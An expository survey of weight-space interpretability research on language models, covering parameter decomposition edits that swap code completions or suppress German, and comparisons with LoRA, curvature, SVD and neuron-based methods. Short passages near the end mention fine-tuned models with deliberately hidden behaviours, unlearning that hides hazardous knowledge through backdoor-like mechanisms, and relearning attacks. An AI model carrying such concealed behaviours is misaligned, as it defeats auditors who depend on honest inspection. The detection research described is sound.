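A follow-up experiment does not require designing a new write direction. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen texts and leaves the rest of each matrix as one large remainder. The chosen texts were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The target model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token table, about three times as many as the model in the emoticon experiment.

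The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the two completions. The researchers chose two pairs of these, one in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP output matrix of the same layer. Within each pair, they swapped the write directions, rescaled them to allow for differences in activation strength, and left the read directions unchanged.

The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. The KL divergence from the original model was below 0.1 nats on most tokens of general text, and the edit didn't disrupt unrelated contexts where the original model predicted "np" or "pd". Training a decomposition doesn't directly reward making write directions swappable, so the swap's success is good evidence that the read and write directions correspond to separate steps in the model's computation.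 The swap may also work better with the later layers than the emoticon edit does, because the model already used both write directions to produce these completions.

The researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs, and they describe short memorised sequences as a relatively easy target. They expect removing general knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the texts and in designing the edit. Lee Sharkey co-wrote both this paper and the one with the emoticon experiment, so the result is not independent confirmation.

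## Rescaling components to remove German: sixteen against one

The emoticon edit and the Python swap both gave subcomponents new write directions. A more limited edit keeps both directions of a subcomponent and changes only its strength. Lucius Bushnaq, first author of the VPD paper, tried this in a Goodfire hackathon project, described in the 25 June 2026 post *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*. The project used the same 67-million-parameter model and decomposition as the VPD paper. The aim was to make the model unable to predict German text while leaving its English intact.

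### Masks as the only trainable numbers

In VPD's training, masks serve to test which subcomponents the model needs. Here the masks of a few chosen subcomponents become the only numbers that fine-tuning can change. Each starts at 1 and has the same value for every token of every text. Leaving aside the small delta component, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W+\sum_{c\in S}(m_c-1)\,U_cV_c^{\top}$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen subcomponents in that matrix and $m_c$ is the mask of subcomponent $c$. A mask of 3 triples what the subcomponent writes, and a mask of −2 makes it write twice its usual output in the opposite direction. VPD never tests masks below 0 or above 1, so its training gives no direct assurance that such values are harmless on other text.

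This kind of fine-tuning can only strengthen, weaken or invert computations that the model already has. Bushnaq notes a common speculation that much of fine-tuning mostly amplifies or suppresses skills from pretraining anyway. Because the method fits so few numbers, it should need very little data. The labels should also help a researcher guess how the edited model will behave on text that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

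Bushnaq also suggests a less restrictive version, which nobody has tried yet. Fine-tuning could change a subcomponent's read or write direction, but only towards the directions of other subcomponents that a researcher picks. The researcher would thus decide which parts of the model may be connected, and training would determine the exact changes.

### How the experiment worked

Bushnaq chose German because it seemed to be the model's best language after English. German counted as removed if its loss rose to chance level, which is 10.83 nats, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The English loss was supposed to rise by less than about 0.1 nats, which is fairly generous given how little this model improved late in its pretraining.

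Training aimed to raise the cross-entropy on German, but only to the chance level. Without that cap, training could have gone on making the model worse at German indefinitely, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Training also aimed to keep the model's predictions on English close to the original ones, using a penalty whose weight varied between runs.

The text in both languages came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Each setting allowed between 2 and 2,048 tokens of German and unlimited English. Each setting had nine runs, each with a different passage of German. Training continued until the loss stopped improving, usually after 300 to 1,700 steps, so even a run with four German tokens involved hundreds of updates.

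Bushnaq tested the edits on Europarl passages with the same content in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The English text came from the Pile instead, which made the test harder because an edit could preserve parliamentary English and still damage other kinds. The test set also included a separate collection of program code.

The sixteen rescaled subcomponents came from a ranking of subcomponents by their relation to German. Eleven are in the last layer, two in the third and three in the first. Fifteen belong to attention output matrices or MLPs, and the other, subcomponent 513, belongs to the last layer's value matrix.

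The main baseline was a rank-one LoRA on each of the 24 decomposed matrices, with about 55,000 trainable parameters in total. A second LoRA had rank four and about 221,000 parameters. A third had rank one and changed only the last layer's value matrix, using 1,536 parameters. For each method and budget, Bushnaq chose the learning rate that damaged German most while keeping the damage to English acceptable.

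### Sixteen subcomponents

With few German tokens, rescaling the sixteen subcomponents brought German to chance and damaged English less than the rank-one LoRAs did. The LoRAs caught up as the number of tokens grew and eventually did better. A LoRA has to learn which directions in each matrix to change, which is hard with only a few tokens. Sixteen masks are much easier to fit, but they are too few to keep improving for long as data is added.

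The damage to other languages was discovered through a mistake. Bushnaq had an AI agent run the experiment and told it to preserve English, rather than everything except German. The agent built a preservation set containing only English, and the error went unnoticed until much later. At 2,048 German tokens, both the sixteen-subcomponent edit and the rank-one LoRA often severely damaged French, Spanish and Italian. The LoRA also sometimes heavily damaged English from the Pile, although it did well on the English it was trained on.

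Both methods spared program code, although neither had any code in its preservation set. The sixteen subcomponents plausibly spared it because the model doesn't treat code as a foreign language. That can't explain the LoRA result, since the LoRA was free to change any of the matrices. Bushnaq tentatively guesses that the model gives some probability to code when it continues English text, so preserving its English predictions also protects the weights it uses for code. This might explain both results.

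### What the labels showed

Bushnaq read the labels of the sixteen subcomponents only after these runs. Most were about foreign or non-English text in general. The post gives their number as 13 in one place and 14 in another; 14 fits the total, because one other label was about German, Swedish and Finnish together, and one was about German alone. The German-only label belonged to value subcomponent 513, which was sixth on the list.

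A ranking could produce such a list because a subcomponent that the model needs for every foreign language can score highly without being specific to German. Rescaling that subcomponent also changes the model's French, and a penalty computed only on English text does not prevent this.

For example, suppose that lowering the mask of a general foreign-language subcomponent by 1 raises the loss by 2 nats on both German and French, while lowering the mask of a German-only subcomponent by 1 raises it by 2 nats on German alone. Neither change affects English. To raise the German loss by 8 nats, training might lower both masks by 2, since they affect German equally, and the French loss would then rise by 4 nats. If training can adjust only the German-only subcomponent, it lowers that mask by 4 and the French loss stays the same.

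### One subcomponent

Bushnaq therefore dropped the other fifteen and trained only the mask of subcomponent 513, which is a single number. Training it on about four German tokens reduced the model's performance on German to chance, while the English loss rose by less than 0.1 nats. The rank-one and rank-four LoRAs on all the matrices needed 32 tokens to do the same.

Four tokens can be enough because training only sets whether the mask goes up or down, and by how much. A LoRA with 55,000 parameters can raise the loss on four particular tokens in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with German as a whole.

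Each run ended in one of two solutions. In one, the mask became negative, so the subcomponent wrote the opposite of its usual signal. In the other, the mask grew very large, and the German loss came close to chance. The negative solution harmed English less. Bushnaq finds this reasonable, since the way to avoid side effects is presumably to suppress German where it occurs, whereas the other solution amplifies a signal until it disrupts the model. To become negative, the mask had to pass from 1 through 0, the value at which the subcomponent is ablated. Training continued past that point, which suggests that ablation isn't enough to bring German all the way to chance.

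At 2,048 German tokens, the methods compared as follows on the other languages:

| Edit | Trainable numbers | French and Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent 513, negative mask | 1 | Almost unchanged | Damaged |
| Sixteen subcomponents | 16 | Often severely damaged | Often severely damaged |
| Rank-one LoRA, value matrix only | 1,536 | Badly damaged | Badly damaged |
| Rank-one LoRA, all matrices | About 55,000 | Often severely damaged | Often severely damaged |
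| Rank-four LoRA, all matrices | About 221,000 | Damaged, but less than with rank one | Damaged, but less than with rank one |

Bushnaq was surprised that the higher rank helped and had no explanation for it.

The LoRA on the value matrix is the most informative baseline. Like the LoRAs in the emoticon experiment, it could in principle have learned exactly the same edit as the single mask. It needed fewer German tokens than the LoRAs on all the matrices, so knowing where to intervene helped. But it still needed more than the single mask, and it slightly but noticeably damaged the model's English. It also damaged its French and Spanish. Most of the single mask's advantage must therefore come from the read and write directions that VPD found, and only part from its location.

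Bushnaq used the labels to predict which change to the edit would protect other languages, and the prediction was right for French and Spanish. This is better evidence for the decomposition than the low token count, because the fine-tuning data contained no French or Spanish and so could not have produced the result.

### Why Italian still suffered

The same prediction failed for Italian. Bushnaq suspected that the label was wrong and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to investigate. Claude's check indicated that subcomponent 513 isn't purely German, and a brief look at some of the texts where it is active seemed to confirm this.

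So the label that had made the edit possible was incomplete. Such gaps matter more when editing than when labelling, because an edit changes the subcomponent's output wherever the subcomponent is active, including in contexts nobody has noticed.

The size of the edit adds to the problem. A mask of −4, for instance, changes the subcomponent's contribution by five times its normal size, so an effect on Italian that was too weak to show up in an ablation could become serious.

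It is unclear what German and Italian have in common here. Italian is much closer to French and Spanish than to German, so linguistic similarity is not an obvious explanation. The subcomponent may serve two functions, or it may track some property of the training text that has little to do with language families. Ablating it on a large multilingual collection could help settle this. Testing more languages would also be useful, because French, Spanish and Italian are a small sample, and the label of another of the sixteen subcomponents suggests that the model processes German partly together with Swedish and Finnish.

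### Choosing between a broad set and a precise piece

The single mask protected French and Spanish because fine-tuning had no access to the general foreign-language subcomponents. This made it less important that the experiment's designer had forgotten to include whole languages in the preservation set. Limiting what an edit can change is useful in practice because nobody can list every behaviour that it should leave alone.

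The same inflexibility becomes a disadvantage when the edit has a side effect that needs correcting. Suppose the edit damages Italian, and Italian is added to the preservation set. If subcomponent 513 is needed for both languages, no value of its mask can remove German without damaging Italian, so the added penalty would only weaken the edit. With sixteen subcomponents, training could lower several masks that affect German and change others to compensate for the damage to Italian, provided the sixteen include suitable ones.

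Bushnaq didn't repeat the experiment with a corrected preservation set, which would have shown how much this matters. With enough French, Spanish and Italian text to preserve, the LoRAs would probably have spared those languages too, and the sixteen-subcomponent edit might have done so with less data. The results therefore show which method is safest when the preservation set is incomplete, but not which is best when it is corrected.

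A compromise is to start with many subcomponents and penalise every change to a mask, so that training selects a few by itself. Bushnaq briefly tried this and it seemed to work, but no follow-up runs have confirmed it. With an English-only preservation set, however, the penalty would not favour a German subcomponent over one for foreign languages in general. It would even favour the general one if that had a larger effect on German, since a smaller change to its mask would be enough. To avoid that, someone would still have to read the labels or supply text in other languages.

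### German that the budget doesn't count

The comparison of four tokens with 32 omits most of the German text used to produce the edit. Bushnaq concedes that the comparison is "cheating" in a sense, because VPD had already processed German text during the decomposition and the labelling model was given examples of it. Even if only one in 10,000 of the decomposition's 13 billion training tokens was German, the decomposition would have used 1.3 million German tokens.

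All the methods also used some German outside their budgets, because Bushnaq tuned the learning rates on a separate set of Europarl passages. Someone with only four tokens of German could not have done this. The tuning doesn't obviously favour one method over another, but it makes the absolute numbers better than they would be in practice.

Decomposing the model only on German text would take less compute, but it would lose much of what made this edit work. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* classifies APD, SPD and VPD as full-data methods because researchers train them on text meant to represent everything the model might receive. Training only on chosen texts leaves the decomposition poorly determined for other inputs. A German-only decomposition might therefore find components that matter for German without showing whether the model also uses them for French.

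The nine runs per setting used different German text but the same decomposition. Separate VPD runs on this model produce rather different subcomponents, and another run might not contain one so nearly specific to German. Repeating the edit on a second decomposition would show how much the result depends on the particular decomposition used.

### Would a sparse autoencoder have done as well?

A commenter on the post asked whether the result was surprising, or whether a sparse autoencoder would have produced the same result. An autoencoder trained on the Pile would have seen just as much German, and its features can be labelled in the same way. The commenter expected VPD to perform better but wanted to know by how much.

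Bushnaq replied that it was hard to say what the equivalent edit would be for a sparse autoencoder, since its directions are not pieces of the weights. One could train a LoRA with its read or write direction fixed to that of a German feature, but the other direction would remain free, so the edit would have many more trainable numbers. One also can't simply rewrite the weight updates in terms of the autoencoder's features, because there are more features than dimensions, and the features are trained to reproduce the model's activations, which doesn't guarantee they reproduce its gradients.

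Another option was a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the activations while the model runs. Bushnaq, who has not worked with steering, doubted that this would be precise enough. A constant push away from German would also apply to English text, and might disturb the model slightly on every token.

But the strength of steering can vary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the MLP output matrices of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Others had presented the edit as a new way of programming weights.

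The German edit has the same form. For an input $x$, it changes the output of the value matrix by

$$W'x-Wx=(m-1)\,(V^{\top}x)\,U$$

The push has a fixed direction, $U$, and its strength depends on how well the input matches $V$. English text usually matches weakly, so the push is small. A sparse autoencoder also has two directions for each feature, one that detects it and one that writes it back. A researcher could take both directions from a German feature and train a single number to set the strength. This would leave out the nonlinear step that sets weak features to zero, but it would be a reasonable counterpart to the edit of subcomponent 513.

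There is some reason to think it would do well. Other researchers have found sparse autoencoder features in larger models that, when ablated, greatly reduce the model's ability in one language and leave the others almost unaffected. For some languages, ablating several features together had more effect than ablating each alone. The German experiment shows that VPD's subcomponents are useful for this task, but showing that they are more useful than features found by other means would require running both edits on the same model.

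### Suppressing German and erasing it

A model can reach chance-level loss on German text without losing what it learned about German. Suppose the original model gives the correct German token a probability of one in 20, a loss of 3.0 nats. If the edit shifts the model's predictions towards another language, every German token might become 2,500 times less likely. The loss would rise to 10.8 nats, but the model would still rank the German tokens in the same order.

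The target model is too small to write coherently in any language, but it can identify which language to continue in. A subcomponent in the last layer's value matrix could plausibly carry a signal that the text is German. Inverting this signal could make the model less likely to produce German while leaving information about German words and grammar intact in other weights. One could test this by comparing the relative probabilities among German tokens before and after the edit.

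The edit is also easy to reverse. All the other weights stay the same, so anyone with the model and the decomposition can set the mask back to 1. Someone without the decomposition could fine-tune the edited model on a little German. If the loss falls much faster than in a model that has never seen German, the edited model still had the knowledge. Bushnaq reports no such test.

Research on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, gives some reason for concern about whether the German edit would survive further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measured how unlearning changes a model's activations, and how much of that change disappears when the model is trained on the removed material again. Most of the change was in the dominant principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and retraining also reversed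 the change most in these directions. The pattern was the same for four unlearning methods, whether the retraining changed all the weights or used LoRAs of rank 8 to 64. Those methods differ from rescaling one subcomponent, and the study's main tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, so the German edit could behave differently. But a large rise in loss straight after an edit is evidently a poor guide to how long the edit will last.

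Suppressing German is enough to stop a model from answering in it by accident. But keeping dangerous knowledge from people who can fine-tune the model requires making that knowledge hard to recover, and changing a single number seems unlikely to achieve that.

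## Other units for reading and editing weights

The German edit worked because VPD had found a useful pair of read and write directions, but finding such pairs with VPD takes a lot of compute. Other methods derive directions in weight space from the model's loss, or compute them directly from a weight matrix. Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic have recently argued that a model's own neurons are mostly understandable, which would make a learned decomposition unnecessary for much of the network.

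### Directions that change the loss on few inputs

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. Their method, L3D, appeared in April 2025, between APD and SPD. For each input, L3D picks a second input at random and measures the divergence $D$ between the model's two outputs. The gradient $\nabla_W D$ records how fast this divergence would change if each weight changed slightly. L3D then learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which should be enough to rebuild the gradient for any pair of inputs:

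$$\nabla_W D\approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D$$

Here $V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one number per direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a gradient. A direction matters for an input if moving the weights along it would make the output more or less like another typical output.

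L3D's directions don't have to add up to the model's weights, so researchers can't simply remove one. Instead, they intervene by adding a multiple of a direction to the weights. In a toy network that squared five inputs, this mainly changed the corresponding output, and other outputs changed noticeably only when the weight change was large.

Chrisman and colleagues also built a toy network whose circuits had to share weights. It had ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs, and each output was a different mixture of the inputs. L3D found ten directions, one per input, and the mixing coefficients calculated from them closely matched the true ones ($r^2=0.92$).

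The largest language model the researchers tried has 8 million parameters and writes simple stories. They decomposed one attention block into 100 directions, using about ten per input, and the part of the gradient that these missed was 40% as large as the gradient itself. One direction mattered mainly after "Thank", where the model predicts "you", and another after phrases like "shook his", where it predicts "head". Both examples come from a cherry-picked list of ten, although the researchers report that most of the 100 directions made sense.

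Like APD, L3D relies on gradients, and Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may behave quite differently further from the trained weights.

### Curvature and memorised text

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move away from their trained values. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire used it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) to separate memorised text from general ability in OLMo-2 7B, a language model about 100 times the size of the one decomposed with VPD. Bushnaq is also a co-author of this paper.

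For each MLP matrix, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded how the matrix's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its output vary together. The principal directions of the inputs, $v_j$, serve as read directions, and those of the gradients, $u_i$, as write directions. Every combination of the two gives a rank-one piece:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\big(u_i^{\top}Wv_j\big)\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

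The estimated curvature of a piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strong the inputs usually are along $v_j$ and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along $u_i$. Computing this estimate requires no extra training, and the pieces add up to the matrix exactly.

Earlier research had linked memorised examples with high curvature, but when Merullo and colleagues averaged curvature over many examples, they found memorisation in the flattest directions. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and 0 along the other passages' directions, while a direction used for grammar has a curvature of 1 on every passage. The average curvature is then 0.1 along each passage's direction and 1 along the grammar direction.

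In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the read directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to non-memorised text. The most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to non-memorised text. Singular value decomposition also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but its components had no consistent order from general to memorised.

The researchers edited the model by keeping the pieces with the highest curvature and deleting the rest. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that needs examples of the text to be forgotten. Their edit suppressed those examples about as well as BalancedSubnet did, suppressed far more of the memorised text that BalancedSubnet had not been given, and kept perplexity lower.

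The edit also had a large off-target effect, harming arithmetic and fact recall, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text held up. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and fact recall rely on narrow, specialised directions. Curvature sorts pieces by how widely the model uses them, which is suitable for removing a broad class of behaviour, but it doesn't identify the piece responsible for one fact or one language.

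### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the easiest alternative to run because it needs no data. But its components are orthogonal, so there are too few of them when a matrix stores more functions than it has dimensions, as in the toy model of superposition.

Singular directions can still be informative. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) trained masks on the singular directions of a transformer for the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Most attention heads used only a few directions strongly, so a whole head is probably too large a unit. But they trained the masks to preserve performance on one task, and the earlier doubts about small circuits found by pruning also apply here.

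Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, cite a 2022 finding by Millidge and Black that singular vectors often correspond to recognisable groups of tokens. They suspected that decomposing a whole matrix at once hides local structure, so they split the matrices of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately. In a middle layer's MLP output matrix, the average component from a block wrote along a direction that carried about 12% of the layer's output, compared with 1.5% for components of the whole matrix.

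Much of this gap may come from their scoring method. With the default settings, the matrix has 18 blocks with two pieces each, or 36 pieces. Thirty-six perpendicular directions can't together account for more than 100% of the output, so their average can't exceed 2.8%. An average of 12% is possible only if directions from different blocks overlap heavily, so that the score counts the shared part more than once. A better comparison would measure how much of the output each set of 36 accounts for together. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that their pieces have human-readable meanings.

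### Interference between readable units

Even when the units are perfectly readable, the connections between them can mislead. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic studied this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied the remaining matrices together to find the direct effect of every unit on every other. The units are tokens, positions, transcoder features and possible next tokens. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights", over 100 times the model's parameter count, because units that shared the residual stream now each have their own connections.

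To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is useless, but ranking weights by size would make it look important. It exists because thousands of tokens share a residual stream of 256 numbers.

Turner and colleagues therefore score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness estimates how far the predictions would move, in KL divergence, if someone removed it:

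$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each possible next token's score and the variance is weighted by the predicted probabilities $p$. If a weight adds 1 to a token with a probability of one half, the formula gives 0.125 nats. If the token has a probability of one in 10,000, it gives 0.00005. A large weight can therefore be almost ineffective if other parts of the model have already ruled its target out.

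Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing the weight, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. It is the more direct measure, but it takes far more computation because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The "utions" weight is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

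Large weights can also cancel each other out. One transcoder feature activates strongly only on newlines, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, subtracts almost the same amount, so position contributes little more than a constant. Someone reading either set of weights alone would think the feature tracks position.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but that still leaves tens of millions of weights. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, so a better score is unlikely to shorten the list much. The researchers conclude that better filtering won't be enough and that better units are needed.

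Parameter decomposition might supply such units, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Multiplying one subcomponent's write direction by a later one's read direction also gives a virtual weight, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in these weights. The connections between VPD subcomponents therefore can't be read from the weights alone, even if each subcomponent has a correct label. The attribution graphs described earlier partly avoid this by measuring influence as the model processes a particular text.

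Virtual weights are also hard to edit. Each one is a product of several matrices, so removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any change in the original parameters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids products by describing each original weight separately, but it uses models trained from the start to have few nonzero weights.

### The case that neurons are already readable

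Parameter decomposition assumes that neurons are poor units because networks pack unrelated functions into them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from Goodfire, disputes this. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools and an older model.

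Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing of patterns in a neuron to the neuron's growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated patterns.

Image models provide a more controlled test. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has almost no neurons that are easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things, even though superposition should get worse when a network has less room.

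The percentages for language models are less certain. Cammarata concedes that they depend on the cutoff for counting an activation and on what counts as one job, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. When they grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits involved, most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

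At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied the outputs of neurons such as the "John" neuron. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. The 1% figure doesn't rule out mixed neurons, because a neuron could contribute one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Changing its output vector would then affect both concepts.

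Outside these two companies, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. This fits the earlier finding that many transcoder features match single neurons.

### Editing with neurons

Rescaling the output vector $w_k$ of neuron $k$ by a mask $m$ changes the MLP output matrix to

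$$W'=W+(m-1)\,w_ke_k^{\top}$$

where $e_k$ is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. This is the formula for the German edit, with a single neuron as the read direction. A neuron is thus already a rank-one piece of the output matrix, and finding it costs nothing.

In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output vectors as steering vectors in open-weight models, and these worked about as well as trained methods. They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviours. The fine-tuned models reused functions the neurons already had. This supports the speculation behind the German experiment, that fine-tuning mostly amplifies or suppresses existing skills.

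Another comparison covered public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that Shone and Dunlap compare to backdoors. The same test could show whether the German edit left the model's knowledge of German in place, since the edit didn't change any MLP weights.

Editing weights may not require a ready-made unit. GPT-6 Astra edited a small Qwen model to stop it from repeating itself in mathematics, building the write direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. Wang and colleagues then improved the edit by training a second vector that sets how strongly the edit applies to each input. This vector acts as a read direction, so their result suggests that choosing the read direction well is worthwhile even when the write direction is already good.

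A direction's effect can change with its strength, whatever the direction's source. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four behaviours at four strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A label describes what a neuron or subcomponent does at its usual strength, so the label may be a poor guide to what happens when someone multiplies that neuron or subcomponent by 20 or combines the change with another edit.

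### How many neurons does a token need?

A neuron can be readable while the model still uses far too many of them at once. The critique *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. It reports a test of 23 open models that asks how many of the most active neurons each model must keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. For the models without experts, the results were:

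| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more for explaining a prediction, because 286,000 labels for one token are impractical to read.

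The critique also questions Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% for the share of neurons kept. Their test left one expert, which processes every token, intact. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share to about 18%, and ranking all the neurons together gives 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type. The router in the model that Tigges and colleagues used depends less on token type, so this explanation may not apply there.

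These tests keep the neurons with the largest activations, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. A method that selected neurons by their effect on the output might need fewer.

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that a description may fit ordinary text but fail where it is most needed. They suggest testing the neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The same objection applies to VPD, because its labels and most of its tests come from samples of the Pile.

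### What a decomposition can still add

Attention has no neurons, but in the 67-million-parameter model its matrices hold a third of the decomposed weights, including the value matrix where the German edit took place. The rows of that matrix are arbitrary, so an editor could not use them in place of neurons. No nonlinear step separates a head's value matrix from its output matrix, so one can mix the numbers in the value vector in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the output matrix without changing what the model does. Some method therefore has to choose the directions. Chrisman and colleagues picked an attention block for L3D partly because sparse autoencoders and similar tools have had trouble there. VPD can also describe a computation that several heads share.

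A decomposition can also separate functions that use the same neurons. Suppose function A activates two neurons at strengths (2, 1), and function B activates them at (1, 2). Switching off either neuron damages both functions. But one subcomponent of the output matrix can have the read direction (2/3, −1/3), which gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and another can have (−1/3, 2/3), which gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Setting the first subcomponent's mask to 0 then removes A and leaves B unchanged.

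The same flexibility helps when one function is spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. One subcomponent can read from all of them, so an editor might need to change only one mask. The emoticon edit worked this way, using a single subcomponent that reads from the whole MLP layer.

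How much this matters depends on how often neurons in real models serve unrelated functions, which Cammarata's estimates suggest is rare in large models. VPD's subcomponents can also combine unrelated functions, and they differ between runs of the decomposition, while the model's neurons stay the same.

No one has yet compared the two approaches on the same model. VPD needs about 205 subcomponents per token, and the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons, but these numbers aren't comparable. The Gemma model is four times as large, and its loss rose by 2.9%, against about 8.5% for VPD. VPD also selects its subcomponents with a trained predictor, while the neuron test uses only the size of the activations.

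A fair comparison of neurons with VPD's MLP subcomponents would train the same kind of predictor, with the same random and adversarial masks, on the 12,288 neurons of the 67-million-parameter model. The attention subcomponents could stay as they are. If reaching the same loss took about as many neurons per token as MLP subcomponents, VPD's learned directions would add little to the description of the MLPs. To compare editing, one could choose neurons by their labels, train their masks on four tokens of German while preserving only the model's English, and measure the damage to its French, Spanish and Italian.

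Even if VPD did better than neurons on that model, the comparison would need to be repeated on a model hundreds of times larger, because the best evidence for readable neurons comes from models of that size. Nobody has yet decomposed a model that large with VPD.
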